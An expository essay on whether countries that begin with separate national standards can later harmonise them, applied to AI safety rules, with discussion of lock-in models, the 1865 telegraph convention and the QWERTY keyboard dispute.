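# Early national standards and later international harmonisation

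## Standards, harmonisation and what "impossible" would mean

Countries often set technical standards separately, for railways, medicines or company accounts, and later find them incompatible. Economists, historians and trade lawyers disagree about whether such a start makes a common international standard impossible, or only slower, more expensive or different in form. In 2026 the question has come up for AI safety, because governments are writing national rules and building national testing bodies while some of them call for international ones. In September a mostly European coalition of more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release, common standards and incident reporting, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026). Neither the United States nor China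 joined, according to The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides*. The United States has a voluntary accord with its leading AI companies that leaves the standards unspecified, and China launched an organisation in July whose tasks include standard setting. Differences between national rules already affect companies. The Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a single AI system can be subject to different legal requirements depending on where its makers develop it, where they offer it and how people use it. If separate beginnings rule out later agreement, governments have a strong reason to delay national rules until an international text exists; if not, delay leaves people less protected in the meantime and gains little.

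### What a standard is, and why countries choose different ones

A standard is a documented specification, test method or rule that many parties follow so that their products, results or decisions fit together. Examples include the paper size that suits every office printer and the procedure a laboratory uses to measure the lead in a toy. In *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, Tassey (1999), an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a standard as the outcome of a reasoned collective choice that "enables agreement on solutions of recurrent problems". He adds that standardisation can also happen without a committee, when one firm's design wins so much of the market that other firms have to build around it, as happened with Microsoft's operating system. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains that World Trade Organization (WTO)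 law uses the term more narrowly, for a voluntary document, and calls a rule that producers must obey a "technical regulation". The wider sense suits this question better, since a national law that demands a particular test can separate two countries as thoroughly as an engineering convention can.

Some standards differ because local needs differ. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a country may depart from an international standard that would not work for it, for instance because of its climate or geography, and may protect health, safety and the environment at the level it considers appropriate. Other differences come from engineering habit. According to *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, George Stephenson gave the first modern railways the track width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, without working out what width would suit a locomotive.

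Countries also regulate at different times. The first to regulate a new product has no foreign standard to copy, and one that regulates it five years later knows more about it. WTO members have to base their rules on international standards only where these exist or are nearly complete, so an early regulator can write its own. Governments can also protect industry by writing rules around what their own firms already make, so that foreign rivals must redesign or retest their products. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, describes the WTO agreement as a balance between preventing such protectionism and leaving governments free to regulate for legitimate purposes. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a rule serves protectionism or a legitimate purpose, and one rule can serve both.

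The cause of a difference between national standards affects how long it lasts. When two countries differ because of habit or timing, there is little reason to keep the difference except the money already spent on it, but when they differ because of local needs or protected industries, somebody wants to keep it.

### Four kinds of standard

Economists usually sort standards by function. Tassey lists four: quality, information (which includes test methods), compatibility, and variety reduction, which means limiting a product to a few sizes or types so that factories can make more of each. Variety reduction has little to do with international agreement on safety. Standards for how an organisation runs itself, which Tassey does not list separately, matter a great deal to such agreement, so they replace variety reduction here. The resulting four kinds behave differently when countries try to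 harmonise them.

Compatibility standards specify what a product needs in order to work with other products. Rail gauge is the classic example, and one in AI is the protocol an AI agent uses to call outside software such as a calendar or a database. *Background of Standards Strategy*, summarising earlier work by the economists Paul David and Shane Greenstein, notes that such standards concern the relation between components, whereas quality and reference standards describe the product as a whole. A mismatch therefore shows up immediately where the components meet. Users care more that everyone has the same version than which version it is, except for those who have already paid for the losing one.

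Measurement and test methods specify how to find something out. An AI example is a procedure for measuring how often a model completes a set of hacking tasks, including how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use and how examiners grade partial success. Two countries can use different methods for years without visible problems, until one has to act on the other's result. Tassey observes that buyers and sellers without an accepted method argue over performance claims, which raises prices and slows sales. Regulators who cannot compare their results are in much the same position.

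Minimum safety levels set how safe a product must be. For AI, this might be a rule that a developer may not release a model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes internationally agreed capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which testing before release becomes compulsory. Different safety levels can coexist more easily than different gauges, since a product that meets the stricter rule will usually meet the laxer one too, and an exporter can build to the stricter. But a safety level also reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and engineering cannot resolve a disagreement between governments about that.

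Management procedures cover what an organisation does and records, such as who assesses a risk, who signs off a release and how soon staff report an accident. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way for the makers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu in support of the chapter describes it as a possible starting point for global standards. A company's investment in a procedure is mostly staff time and paperwork. One set of records can often satisfy two governments if there is a crosswalk, a table that maps one framework's requirements onto another's.

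A single law often combines several kinds of standard. A law on dangerous models may include a threshold, a test for whether a model has crossed it, and a procedure for testers to follow. Countries can agree on the test and still disagree about the threshold, so AI rules can converge in some parts and not in others.

### Why early choices persist

A standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out in *Coordination and Lock-In* that speakers of a language gain when other people learn it, because they have more people to talk to.

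The installed base is the equipment, software, data, skills and laws already built around a standard. In a house, it includes the wall sockets and every appliance with a matching plug. Conversion cost is the cost of moving the installed base from one standard to another. A family that takes its appliances abroad pays for new plugs and replaces whatever will not run on the local voltage. A country must also pay to coordinate the change so that everyone switches at about the same time. It cannot just wait for the old equipment to wear out. Puffert explains that each replacement part must match the parts still in service, so a standard can outlive all the equipment first built to it.

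Path dependence describes a process whose outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on underlying costs and preferences. The first few people to cross a field of long grass tread down a line, and later walkers follow it because the going is easier, so the path ends up wherever the first walkers happened to go. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a numerical example, which Puffert reproduces. Adopters arrive one after another and choose between techniques A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B. An adopter's preferred technique is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8, and each technique is worth 1 more for every ten people who have already adopted it. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, a newcomer who prefers B gets 10 + *b*/10 from B and 8 + *a*/10 from A. Once *a* exceeds *b* by more than 20, that newcomer will choose A, and so will everybody who follows.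 If a few more people who prefer B had arrived early, everybody would have ended up choosing B.

Lock-in occurs when users keep a standard because the losses from switching would outweigh the gains, even if another standard would serve all of them better. The usual example, though contested, is the QWERTY keyboard, which a typist with twenty years' experience will not give up for a faster layout. Puffert reports that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the literature on lock-in, cite studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at between two and six percent at most. If these figures are right, typists lose little by staying with QWERTY.

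Path dependence is different from lock-in to a bad result, though the two are easily confused. In Arthur's example the outcome depends on history, yet neither technique is better for everyone. *Path dependence*, another survey of the concept, explicitly separates the two and reserves the term "qwerty-effects" for cases in which markets settle on a worse outcome than they could have had. Lock-in is also a matter of degree, and Farrell and Klemperer remark that it is "seldom absolute".

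### From separation to a common standard

Harmonisation means replacing differing national standards with one common standard, or changing them until they require the same thing. In EU law, however, "harmonised standards" are European standards that the European Commission requests, and they need not match standards outside Europe. *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*, from the Norwegian regulator Havtil, describes how these standards will specify technical requirements and documentation procedures under the AI Act. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with EU law.

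Countries that do not harmonise have other ways of living with a difference. In order of closeness, the possible end states are these:

1. Permanent separation. Each country keeps its own standard, and a product or test result from one is of no use in the other. An exporter makes two versions or stays at home.
2. Converters. A converter is a device, program or procedure that lets systems built to different standards work together, like a traveller's plug adapter. Both standards stay as they are, and somebody bears the cost of each crossing.
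3. Mutual recognition. Each country accepts the other's tests, certificates or rules without making them identical. The WTO agreement encourages this both for test results and for foreign rules that achieve the same objectives. It also lets a country ask for evidence that the foreign testing body is competent, and accept results only from bodies that the exporting country has designated.
4. Partly common rules. Countries share some elements, perhaps the definitions, the test method or the form for reporting an accident, and keep their own versions of the rest.
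5. One common standard. The same requirement applies everywhere.

A country may stop at any of these end states, and the closest is not always the best. Countries can also share a standard without sharing an authority. Komaitis wants AI governance to copy the Internet, where separate organisations handle separate functions and common protocols connect them. He is wary of the proposal by Finland, Norway and their partners to explore a new international institution. The wording of a rule also affects which end states countries can reach. A foreign product with a different design, however safe, fails a rule that prescribes a design, but it can pass one that prescribes a level of performance. Tassey and the WTO agreement both favour performance-based rules.

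Much of the disagreement about whether harmonisation "failed" in an industry arises because people count different outcomes on this list as success. If countries agree only to mutual recognition, someone who expected a common standard will call that a failure, while others will consider the problem solved.

### Three claims of different strength

"Separate national standards make later harmonisation impossible" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

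Taken literally, "impossible" means that once countries have built on incompatible standards, no feasible mixture of money, deadlines and institutions will bring them to a common one. A single good counterexample, in which parties with large installed bases on incompatible standards later adopted a common one, would refute this as a general law. Puffert (2000), in *The standardization of track gauge on North American railways, 1830-1890*, describes a possible counterexample, in which nine separate gauge regions in the 1860s eventually gave way to a continental standard. However, those parties were railways on one continent, and refuting a narrower claim about sovereign states, or about matters of national security, would require separate counterexamples.

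Cases of lasting separation do not prove the literal claim of impossibility. Changes of gauge at national borders and within India and Australia are still expensive for commerce, according to Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, but a difference can last simply because nobody has found it worth the cost of removing. Liebowitz and Margolis regard an apparently inferior outcome as the most efficient one available when a remedy would cost more than it brought in. A difference would persist whether removing it was impossible or just not worthwhile, and only figures for the costs and benefits of converting can distinguish the two.

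Any definition of "impossible" also needs a time limit, because an agreement on AI that comes after the danger may be no more useful than no agreement. According to The Indian Express' column on China, a United Nations expert group on cyber security first met in 2004 and produced its eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour in 2015. The columnist doubts that such a slow process can keep up with a technology whose capabilities change every few months.

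A weaker claim is that harmonisation costs more the longer it is delayed, because the installed base grows. Evidence that late adopters paid no more than early ones for comparable systems would refute it. This could happen if they converted when the equipment was due for replacement anyway, or if better conversion equipment had become available. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the total cost can rise while the cost per user falls, and the benefit of a common standard can grow faster than the total cost as trade between the countries increases. Waiting may also have value. Tassey warns that standardisation can prolong an existing generation of technology by discouraging investment in the next, so an early agreement on a poor standard may cost less at first but more in the end.

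The most modest claim is that early divergence changes the form of the eventual agreement, so that countries that started with different standards end up with converters or mutual recognition instead of a common standard. This is hard to refute, because almost any outcome can be called "a different form" afterwards. It becomes testable if its defenders name the expected form in advance and compare industries that started with different national standards with similar industries that started with a shared one. If both groups end up equally close to a common standard, early divergence did not change the form. If even countries that started with a shared standard prefer mutual recognition, something other than early divergence explains the preference.

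Four positions on these claims recur in the literature and in policy debate. The first is that early divergence locks in, because network effects and the installed base make it less and less attractive for a country to abandon its own standard. The second is that countries repair divergence once it becomes costly enough, because those who stand to gain will find a way to pay for the change. The third is that converters and mutual recognition provide most of the benefit of a common standard, so one is seldom necessary. The fourth is that conflicting interests affect whether countries harmonise more than conversion costs do. Farrell and Klemperer lend this view some support by observing that coordination is especially hard when each party would prefer a different common outcome.

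## The case that early divergence becomes permanent

The argument that divergence becomes permanent works even if everyone chooses sensibly. A country adopts a standard when it needs one, and network effects and a growing installed base then make the standard hard to abandon, though nobody planned this. By the time the mismatch with other countries has become expensive, all of them might gain from a common standard, but each would lose by being the first to give up its own. If this is right, the only good time for governments to agree on common rules is at the beginning.

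Economists developed the parts of this argument in the 1980s using models of firms and consumers, and writers on AI governance have since applied it to national AI rules.

### Arthur's queue of adopters

W. Brian Arthur set out the full model behind the earlier example of techniques A and B in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It was published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, publication took six years and 14 rewrites because the paper challenged economic orthodoxy so strongly.

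In the full model, adopters again choose one after another, with half preferring A and half B. But each must choose when their old equipment breaks down, so nobody can wait to see what others do.

A technology locks in once its lead exceeds a critical value, which is the strength of the opposing preference divided by the value each adoption adds. In the earlier example this was 2/0.1 = 20. Suppose instead that one type of adopter values B 5 units above A, and each past adoption adds 0.5 to a technology's value. The critical lead is then 5/0.5 = 10, and once A is 11 ahead, every newcomer picks it. A weaker preference or a stronger network effect lowers the critical lead.

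Now suppose the other type prefers A by the same margin, so that B takes over if it gets 11 ahead. Each person in the queue is equally likely to be of either type, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. If the queue is endless, one technology is certain to get 11 ahead eventually, after 121 adopters on average. An observer who knows all the preferences and payoffs, but not the order of the queue, cannot predict which technology will win. Arthur uses the phrase "historical small events" for the things unknown to the observer that determine this order.

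If one group has a stronger preference, the option it prefers is more likely to win, but not certain to. If the first group preferred A by 10 units, B would have to be 21 ahead for them to choose it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model, connects it with the gambler's ruin problem in probability theory. The formula for that problem gives A a 21/32 chance of winning, or about two in three.

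In the model, small subsidies also stop working as one technology's lead grows. When A is 11 adopters ahead, someone who prefers B is only half a unit better off with A, and a small subsidy to B would reverse the choice. After another hundred adopters, A is 111 ahead and the difference is 50.5 units. Arthur concludes that marginal taxes and subsidies have no effect once a technology has locked in, while a subsidy large enough to change adopters' choices could drive the leading technology out altogether.

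The better technology can also lose. Suppose all adopters are alike, and technology A is worth 10 to each of them plus 0.1 for every past adoption of A, while B is worth 8 plus 0.3 for every past adoption of B. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 38 after the same number. Chance plays no part in this version. Each adopter chooses what is best today and has no reason to accept less now to develop B for later adopters.

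Arthur's model assumes that each adopter chooses once and holds the choice "thereafter". The winning technology attracts all the newcomers, and the people who chose the loser keep it. Their share of the market shrinks towards zero only because newcomers never stop arriving. This simplification is reasonable for studying which of two engines the next car buyer will choose, but it cannot show whether countries that have already chosen can switch, because it assumes that they cannot. Puffert's model of railway gauge, by contrast, lets railways convert.

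### From one market to many countries

In a single market, Arthur's process ends with nearly everybody on one standard, which is what advocates of harmonisation want. It produces lasting divergence only if it runs separately in each country. Arthur describes something close to this in his discussion of road and rail freight. If each mode gets cheaper as its traffic grows, well-timed lobbying or a new industrial district can put one ahead, and different modes may come to dominate in different countries.

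When countries settle on standards separately, they normally diverge. If five countries each choose A or B independently with even odds, the chance that all five choose the same one is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16.

Whether the difference then lasts depends on how much users value sharing a standard with users abroad. Suppose a firm is choosing a standard when 100 other domestic firms use B and 300 foreign firms use A. If each domestic firm on the same standard is worth 0.5 to it and each foreign one 0.1, B is worth 50 and A is worth 30, so the firm chooses B. If trade grows until each foreign firm is worth 0.2, A is worth 60 and a new firm will choose it. The case for permanence must therefore also assume either that domestic contacts will remain worth more in total than foreign ones, or that firms already using B will find it too expensive to switch.

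### Who goes first

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied users who share a standard and could switch to a better one. They found that if users have complete information and identical preferences, the benefits of sharing a standard cannot trap them in an inferior one.

An invented example shows why. Two governments share an old standard that is worth 5 to each. If both move to a new standard, each gets 8. If only one moves, it gets 2 and the other gets 3. Once the first government moves, the second will follow, because 8 is better than 3. The first knows this, so it moves. With more governments, the same reasoning works backwards from the last to the first. Farrell and Klemperer agree that fully sequential choice removes the most extreme traps, if one trusts long chains of such reasoning.

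The trap can return if governments have incomplete information about each other. Suppose each government would follow if the other moved first, but believes there is only a 40 percent chance that the other would do the same. Moving first is then worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 on average. Each can count on 5 by waiting, so both wait even though both want the change.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when a transition has to be gradual, the early movers bear a disproportionate share of the losses from temporary incompatibility. Suppose ten countries share a standard, and each gets 1 point a year for every partner on the same standard, so 9 points in all. A new standard is worth 3 extra points a year to any country that uses it, but only one country can change over each year. In the first year, the country that moves loses nine partners, while each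 of the others loses one. Its yearly total falls from 9 points to 3, then rises to 4, then 5, and so on. From the tenth year all ten countries are 3 points a year better off than before, but the first country to move does not recover its losses until the end of the fifteenth. Few elected governments plan that far ahead. If no country is willing to move first, the result is excess inertia, in which users stay with the old standard even though they would all gain from moving together.

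Countries can also make the opposite mistake and switch when they shouldn't. A country that leaves the old standard takes a partner away from every country that stays, and it has no reason to consider their loss. Once seven of the ten have left, the eighth has two partners on the old standard and could have seven on the new one. It would switch even if the new standard were 3 points a year worse, because 7 − 3 is more than 2. Farrell and Saloner call it "excess momentum" when users move to a new standard too readily and strand those who built on the old one. People who cite their paper only to show that standards are too hard to change leave out this result.

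### How far governments resemble firms

Much of what these models describe also applies to governments. The order in which countries legislate depends on small events in Arthur's sense, such as an election, a scandal or the expiry of an old law. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "excess early power" for cases where early adopters' preferences count for more than those of later adopters, and the first large jurisdiction to regulate a technology may have such power over countries that copy it. Farrell and Saloner's results on business strategy also have rough equivalents. They found that announcing a product in advance can be critical, and a government that publishes a draft law years before it takes effect may persuade others to hold off writing their own. They also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out for good, and a government that offers foreign regulators free training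 and use of its test laboratories is in effect cutting the price of its standard.

The analogy is weaker when there are few adopters. Arthur's results are certain only when the queue of adopters is endless, and he says that lock-in is somewhat less than certain with a finite number. In a small group, it can be unlikely. With twenty adopters and the figures used above, the chance that either technology ever gets the 11 ahead needed for lock-in is about 2 percent. But one large country may matter as much to its partners as dozens of small adopters. If each adoption added 2.5 units instead of 0.5, a lead of three would be enough, and it would take nine adopters on average to reach it. The model cannot show which of these cases is closer to the situation of states.

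Governments also have options that the adopters in these models lack. They can talk before they choose, and Farrell and Klemperer note that consensus bodies can help to prevent a split. They can make commitments that depend on what others do. Farrell and Klemperer describe such contingent contracts as promising in theory but little used in markets, but states use them routinely. Many treaties take effect only after a stated number of countries have ratified them, so no country has to go first alone. Governments can also agree to change their rules on the same date. No government then has to change its rules first, although the people who follow those rules may still bear the burden of being first to change their machines and habits.

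Markets split between rival standards sometimes adopt a common one. Rysman (2003), in *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, describes two types of 56K modem, used to connect home computers to the Internet by telephone, which rival groups of firms introduced at almost the same time in early 1997. The modems performed equally well, but customers whose Internet provider used the other type got only 33K. According to Rysman, most earlier models would have predicted a quick win for one side, but sales of both were very disappointing. He argues that providers split between the two standards to avoid competing with each other on price, and that customers waited to see which would prevail. The rivals turned to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which issued a common standard in early 1998, and sales rose sharply.

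The modem split lasted about a year before an international body ended it. The split had kept sales low, so there was little equipment to convert. Those who argue that early divergence becomes permanent can fairly reply that this split was resolved in time, while their argument is about attempts at harmonisation that come too late.

### The closing window for AI

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) take a position close to that reply in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, an article on making AI rules and systems compatible across borders. They argue that reconciling incompatible systems once they are entrenched takes considerably more effort than setting standards early. AI companies are already deploying their systems at scale, while governments have yet to agree on definitions, measurement methods or safety procedures. They write that the window for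 coordination "may be rapidly closing" as national approaches become established in institutions.

A longer report, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), which the same four authors wrote for a research centre in Montreal with funding from Google's charitable arm, makes the point more strongly, saying that late reconciliation takes "exponentially more effort and resources". It also distinguishes between technical systems, which people can sometimes reconcile afterwards, and regulatory frameworks, for which the political and economic costs rise dramatically with time. The distinction is useful because a regulatory framework, unlike a protocol, has an agency, a budget, a body of case law and officials whose careers depend on it.

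The evidence does not establish that costs grow exponentially. That would require figures for converting comparable systems at several dates, and Faveri and colleagues offer case histories instead. One is the EU's INSPIRE Directive on environmental data, where member states had to rework systems that had grown up separately. Another is nanomaterials. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, but laboratories measured particles in different ways and so could classify the same material differently. The NanoDefine project, which ran from 2013 to 2018, compared more than forty measuring techniques, validated procedures and built a software tool to help users choose among them. Faveri and colleagues present this as an expensive retrofit, which it was, but it also succeeded, and the tool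 could accommodate the Commission's revised definition of 2022. The case therefore supports the claim that delay costs money, but not that delay is fatal. It also shows that agreeing early on a definition does little good without an agreed way to measure.

It is unclear what countries can no longer achieve once the window closes. The report treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively the same idea, simplifying the rules. But countries that have missed the chance of a single standard may still manage mutual recognition. Faveri and colleagues therefore argue that late agreement costs more, though they do not say that it becomes impossible.

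### Was the telegraph convention early?

Faveri and colleagues cite the International Telegraph Convention, which twenty states signed in Paris in 1865, as an example of timely agreement. They say the delegates agreed on common standards while the telegraph was still expanding, before incompatible systems became entrenched, and so prevented the fragmentation that later affected other technologies. If their account is accurate, the convention is a good precedent for acting on AI now.

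The history in their own report is hard to reconcile with this claim. Faveri and colleagues write that before 1865, nations had independently adopted incompatible telegraph systems. The French used Breguet needle instruments with their own signalling patterns, the German Siemens system had different electrical standards and codes, and clerks at the frontier had to copy out messages by hand and send them on. ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements* describes the office that France and the Grand Duchy of Baden shared in Strasbourg in 1852. One of its two employees, a Frenchman, wrote the telegram from Paris on a form and handed it across the table to his colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on.

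Governments began to deal with this problem long before the Paris conference, at first in pairs and then in regional groups. In October 1849 Prussia and Austria signed a treaty for a line between Berlin and Vienna, with a common station at the border. Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates. The next year the two states formed the Austro-German Telegraph Union with Bavaria and Saxony. The *State Treaty between Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony of 25 July 1850*, published in the General Imperial Journal of Laws and Government, gives the union's purpose as a telegraph system under standard rules for public and private traffic. In 1851 the members decided to connect their international lines physically and to use Morse apparatus on all of them, according to ITU's 150th-anniversary history, *Paris, 1865* (2015).

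France, Belgium, Switzerland and Sardinia were among the founders of a second group, the West European Telegraph Union, in 1855. Europe now had two regional unions with separate conventions. Belgium, France and Prussia tried to bridge them with agreements in 1852, 1855 and 1858, and eleven more states joined the 1858 agreement by 1861. The western union's members prepared a further convention at Berne in 1858, which the Austro-German union joined the following year. These efforts made the rules more alike but also added more rules. According to ITU, one telegram might come under three different conventions, one after another or separately, depending on its route.

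The Paris conference of 1865 thus merged existing arrangements. France's foreign minister, who chaired it, said his government chiefly wanted a single convention to bridge the two main ones and a uniform rate to replace charges by zone. By then France had been running electric telegraph lines for twenty years, and the older of the two unions was fifteen years old. The ITU counts only 11 of the 63 articles in the new convention and its regulations as innovations.

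So the convention is a better example of agreement after divergence than of agreement before it. States first built separate systems, then formed regional blocs with different rules, and still arrived at a common treaty. Several things made this easier. The western union had copied most of its convention from the Austro-German one, changing mainly the rates and the permitted languages. One ITU history describes the two sets of rules as similar though not totally consistent and another describes "a wide difference", but both report that one was modelled on the other. The members of the older union had already settled on Morse equipment for international lines, and the conventions between the blocs had promoted it too. The new rules took effect for all the signatories on 1 January 1866, so no state had to adopt them before the others.

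Most of the states also owned their telegraph networks, which helped because they could change them by order. Britain, whose extensive network was privately owned, took no part in the conference. ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference* reports that the participants expected the British companies to follow the treaty in practice. Governments that want common AI standards are mostly in Britain's position, since private companies own the leading systems.

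Faveri and colleagues could answer that the networks of 1865 were small by later standards, and that the Austro-German union of 1850, at least, came early. Both points are fair. The union began only a few years after its members' first electric lines, and its convention made the later merger easier by serving as a template. That supports a narrower conclusion, that early agreement among some countries can help a wider agreement later, even if rival groups form in between. It does not support the claim that the window for agreement closes when systems become entrenched, unless someone defines "entrenched" in advance. Otherwise, every successful agreement could be taken to show that the window was still open, and no case could count against the claim.

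### Can happen, must happen, and lasts

The models do show that lock-in can happen. In Arthur's model, adopters who are rational and fully informed when they choose can still end up with the worse technology. In Farrell and Saloner's model, users can all want a change and still fail to make it. The claim that sensible governments would never let a bad division persist therefore does not refute the case for permanence.

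Arthur gives several conditions under which lock-in does not happen. If the return on each further adoption eventually levels off, two technologies can share the market indefinitely. If the lead a technology needs for lock-in grows quickly enough as the market expands, it may never get far enough ahead. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, the market divides fairly predictably. Evidence, rather than a model, is needed to determine whether the benefit of a shared AI test levels off after ten countries or keeps rising to a hundred.

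Arthur's model can't show how long lock-in lasts, because no adopter in it can leave. Farrell and Saloner studied leaving in 1985 and 1986, and found that users may abandon a standard too slowly or too fast. To show that a division between countries is permanent, one would have to assume that conversion is possible at a price, and then show that those who would gain from a common standard could not or would not pay it.

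## The case that costly divergence gets repaired

If a mismatch between two standards wastes a million dollars a year, anyone who can remove it and keep part of the saving will make money. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis built their criticism of the lock-in literature on this idea. They accept that history matters and that standards are expensive to change, but they doubt that people will pass up a large, known gain when they have a workable way to collect it. If they are right, and if their reasoning applies to governments as well as firms, most lasting national differences are not worth removing.

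They first attacked the QWERTY example, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). In *Network Externality* (1994) they argued that network effects are important, but that economists had not documented cases in which these effects made markets fail. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) presents the general theory, which distinguishes three degrees of path dependence.

### Three degrees of path dependence

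In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a factory owner's choice of power system affects the plant for decades, but the owner took those decades into account when choosing.

In second-degree path dependence, people make the best choice they can with the information they have, but it turns out badly and they regret it. This would have happened if buyers in the 1970s had settled on the VHS format for video recorders, and its rival, Sony's Betamax, had later proved to have more potential than anyone could have known at the time.

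Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. Suppose all owners of VHS machines knew they would gain by switching to Betamax together, even after paying for new machines, and had a practical way to arrange the switch. If they stayed with VHS because each expected the others to stay, that would be a third-degree case. So would a past error that people could have avoided with what they knew then, even if it is too late to correct it now.

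Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a failure, because only in that case could anyone have done better. Their test is whether the bad outcome is "remediable", a term they take from the economist Oliver Williamson. An outcome is remediable if there is a feasible way to reach a better one and the benefits exceed all the costs, including those of organising the change.

Two countries might, for example, require different laboratory tests for the same chemical. If a common test would cost 50 million dollars to introduce and save exporters 20 million, keeping both tests is a nuisance but not an error. If it would save them 200 million, and the countries could arrange the change but did not, they would be making a third-degree error.

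Liebowitz and Margolis's history of video recorders contradicts the popular story that the worse format won. Sony launched the Betamax in April 1975 with a one-hour tape and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The larger VHS cassette held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and they chose VHS despite Sony's head start. But most households had yet to buy a recorder in 1977, so the case shows that an early lead can be overcome while the installed base is small. It is weaker evidence about countries that have built on their standards for fifty years.

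### How the gain can pay for the repair

Sometimes users can repair a divergence just by changing standards together. In the earlier example, ten countries changed one at a time, and the first to move needed fifteen years to recover its losses. If all ten had changed on the same day, each would have been 3 points a year better off immediately. The railways of the southern United States coordinated in this way when they changed their gauge in 1886.

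If some users would lose by the change, those who gain can compensate them with a side payment. Suppose a common standard is worth 60 to each of two countries, and the cheapest way to get one is for the second country to convert at a cost of 90. The second country would lose 30, so it refuses. But the first would gain 60, so it can pay the second 45, leaving both 15 better off. If conversion cost 130, no payment could make both better off, and Liebowitz and Margolis would call it efficient to keep two standards.

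Common ownership makes the payment unnecessary. A company that owns two incompatible networks bears the whole cost of the mismatch and would receive the whole saving from removing it, so it can decide by comparing the cost with the saving, without negotiating with anybody.

A sponsor can also bear the early losses and recoup them later. In the earlier example in which the better technology lost, A was worth 10 plus 0.1 for each past adoption, and B was worth 8 plus 0.3. If a firm owns B, it can pay the first adopter 2 to choose B, the second 1.7, and so on, for a total of 7.7 across seven adopters. From the eighth adopter onwards, adopters prefer B without a subsidy, so the firm can charge a fee that rises by 0.3 each time. It recovers the 7.7 by the fifteenth adopter. If A also has an owner who offers subsidies, B's owner can afford to bid more, because B will create more value in the end.

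Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that an avoidable lock-in in Arthur's model depends on restrictive assumptions about knowledge. Somebody must know that technology B is better, or the error was not avoidable, but must also fail to profit from that knowledge by buying the technology, coordinating the adopters or selling them the information. This is a good criticism of applying the model to products with patents and owners. It is weaker for standards that nobody owns, where a sponsor pays for the conversion and everyone else benefits for free. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that free riders, and participants who hold out for a better price, may matter.

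Their test also makes the theory hard to refute. If nobody repairs a costly division, they can answer that organising the repair must have cost more than it was worth. That may be true, but by this reasoning any division that lasts will look efficient. To test the theory, one would have to estimate the costs and benefits of conversion before knowing whether anyone converted.

Economists have also asked whether moving to the better standard is always an improvement. *QWERTY is efficient* (2016) presents a model in which users choose between two networks at different times. The worse network survives only when that is efficient, but users sometimes move to the better network when they should not. The second result resembles Farrell and Saloner's excess momentum. Both suggest that an observer cannot identify a mistake by comparing the two standards without considering the cost of moving between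 them.

### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the type bars from jamming, and Remington put the machine on the market. In 1880 there were hardly more than 5,000 machines with this layout in the United States, and new mechanisms soon made the layout unnecessary. But by then people were learning to touch-type on it. Employers bought machines that typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Because manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply and typists could not change their habits as easily, the other manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that competition had driven the industry into "the wrong system".

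He supported this with US Navy experiments from the 1940s on the rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the experiments, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within their first ten days back at full-time work. If so, an employer would recover the retraining cost more than twenty times in a year, and every typing pool that kept QWERTY would be making a clear third-degree error.

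*Typing Errors* (1996), a magazine version of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument published in *Reason*, describes the Navy report, which they obtained from an organisation that promotes the Dvorak layout after searching several libraries. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while another 18 given further training on QWERTY improved by only 28 percent. But the report does not explain how the Navy chose the typists, and it calculates the two groups' gains differently. It compares the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which makes the QWERTY improvement look smaller. According to a later investigator, August Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, ran the experiment.

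Earle Strong compared the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they took well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old QWERTY speeds. He then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on better QWERTY training.

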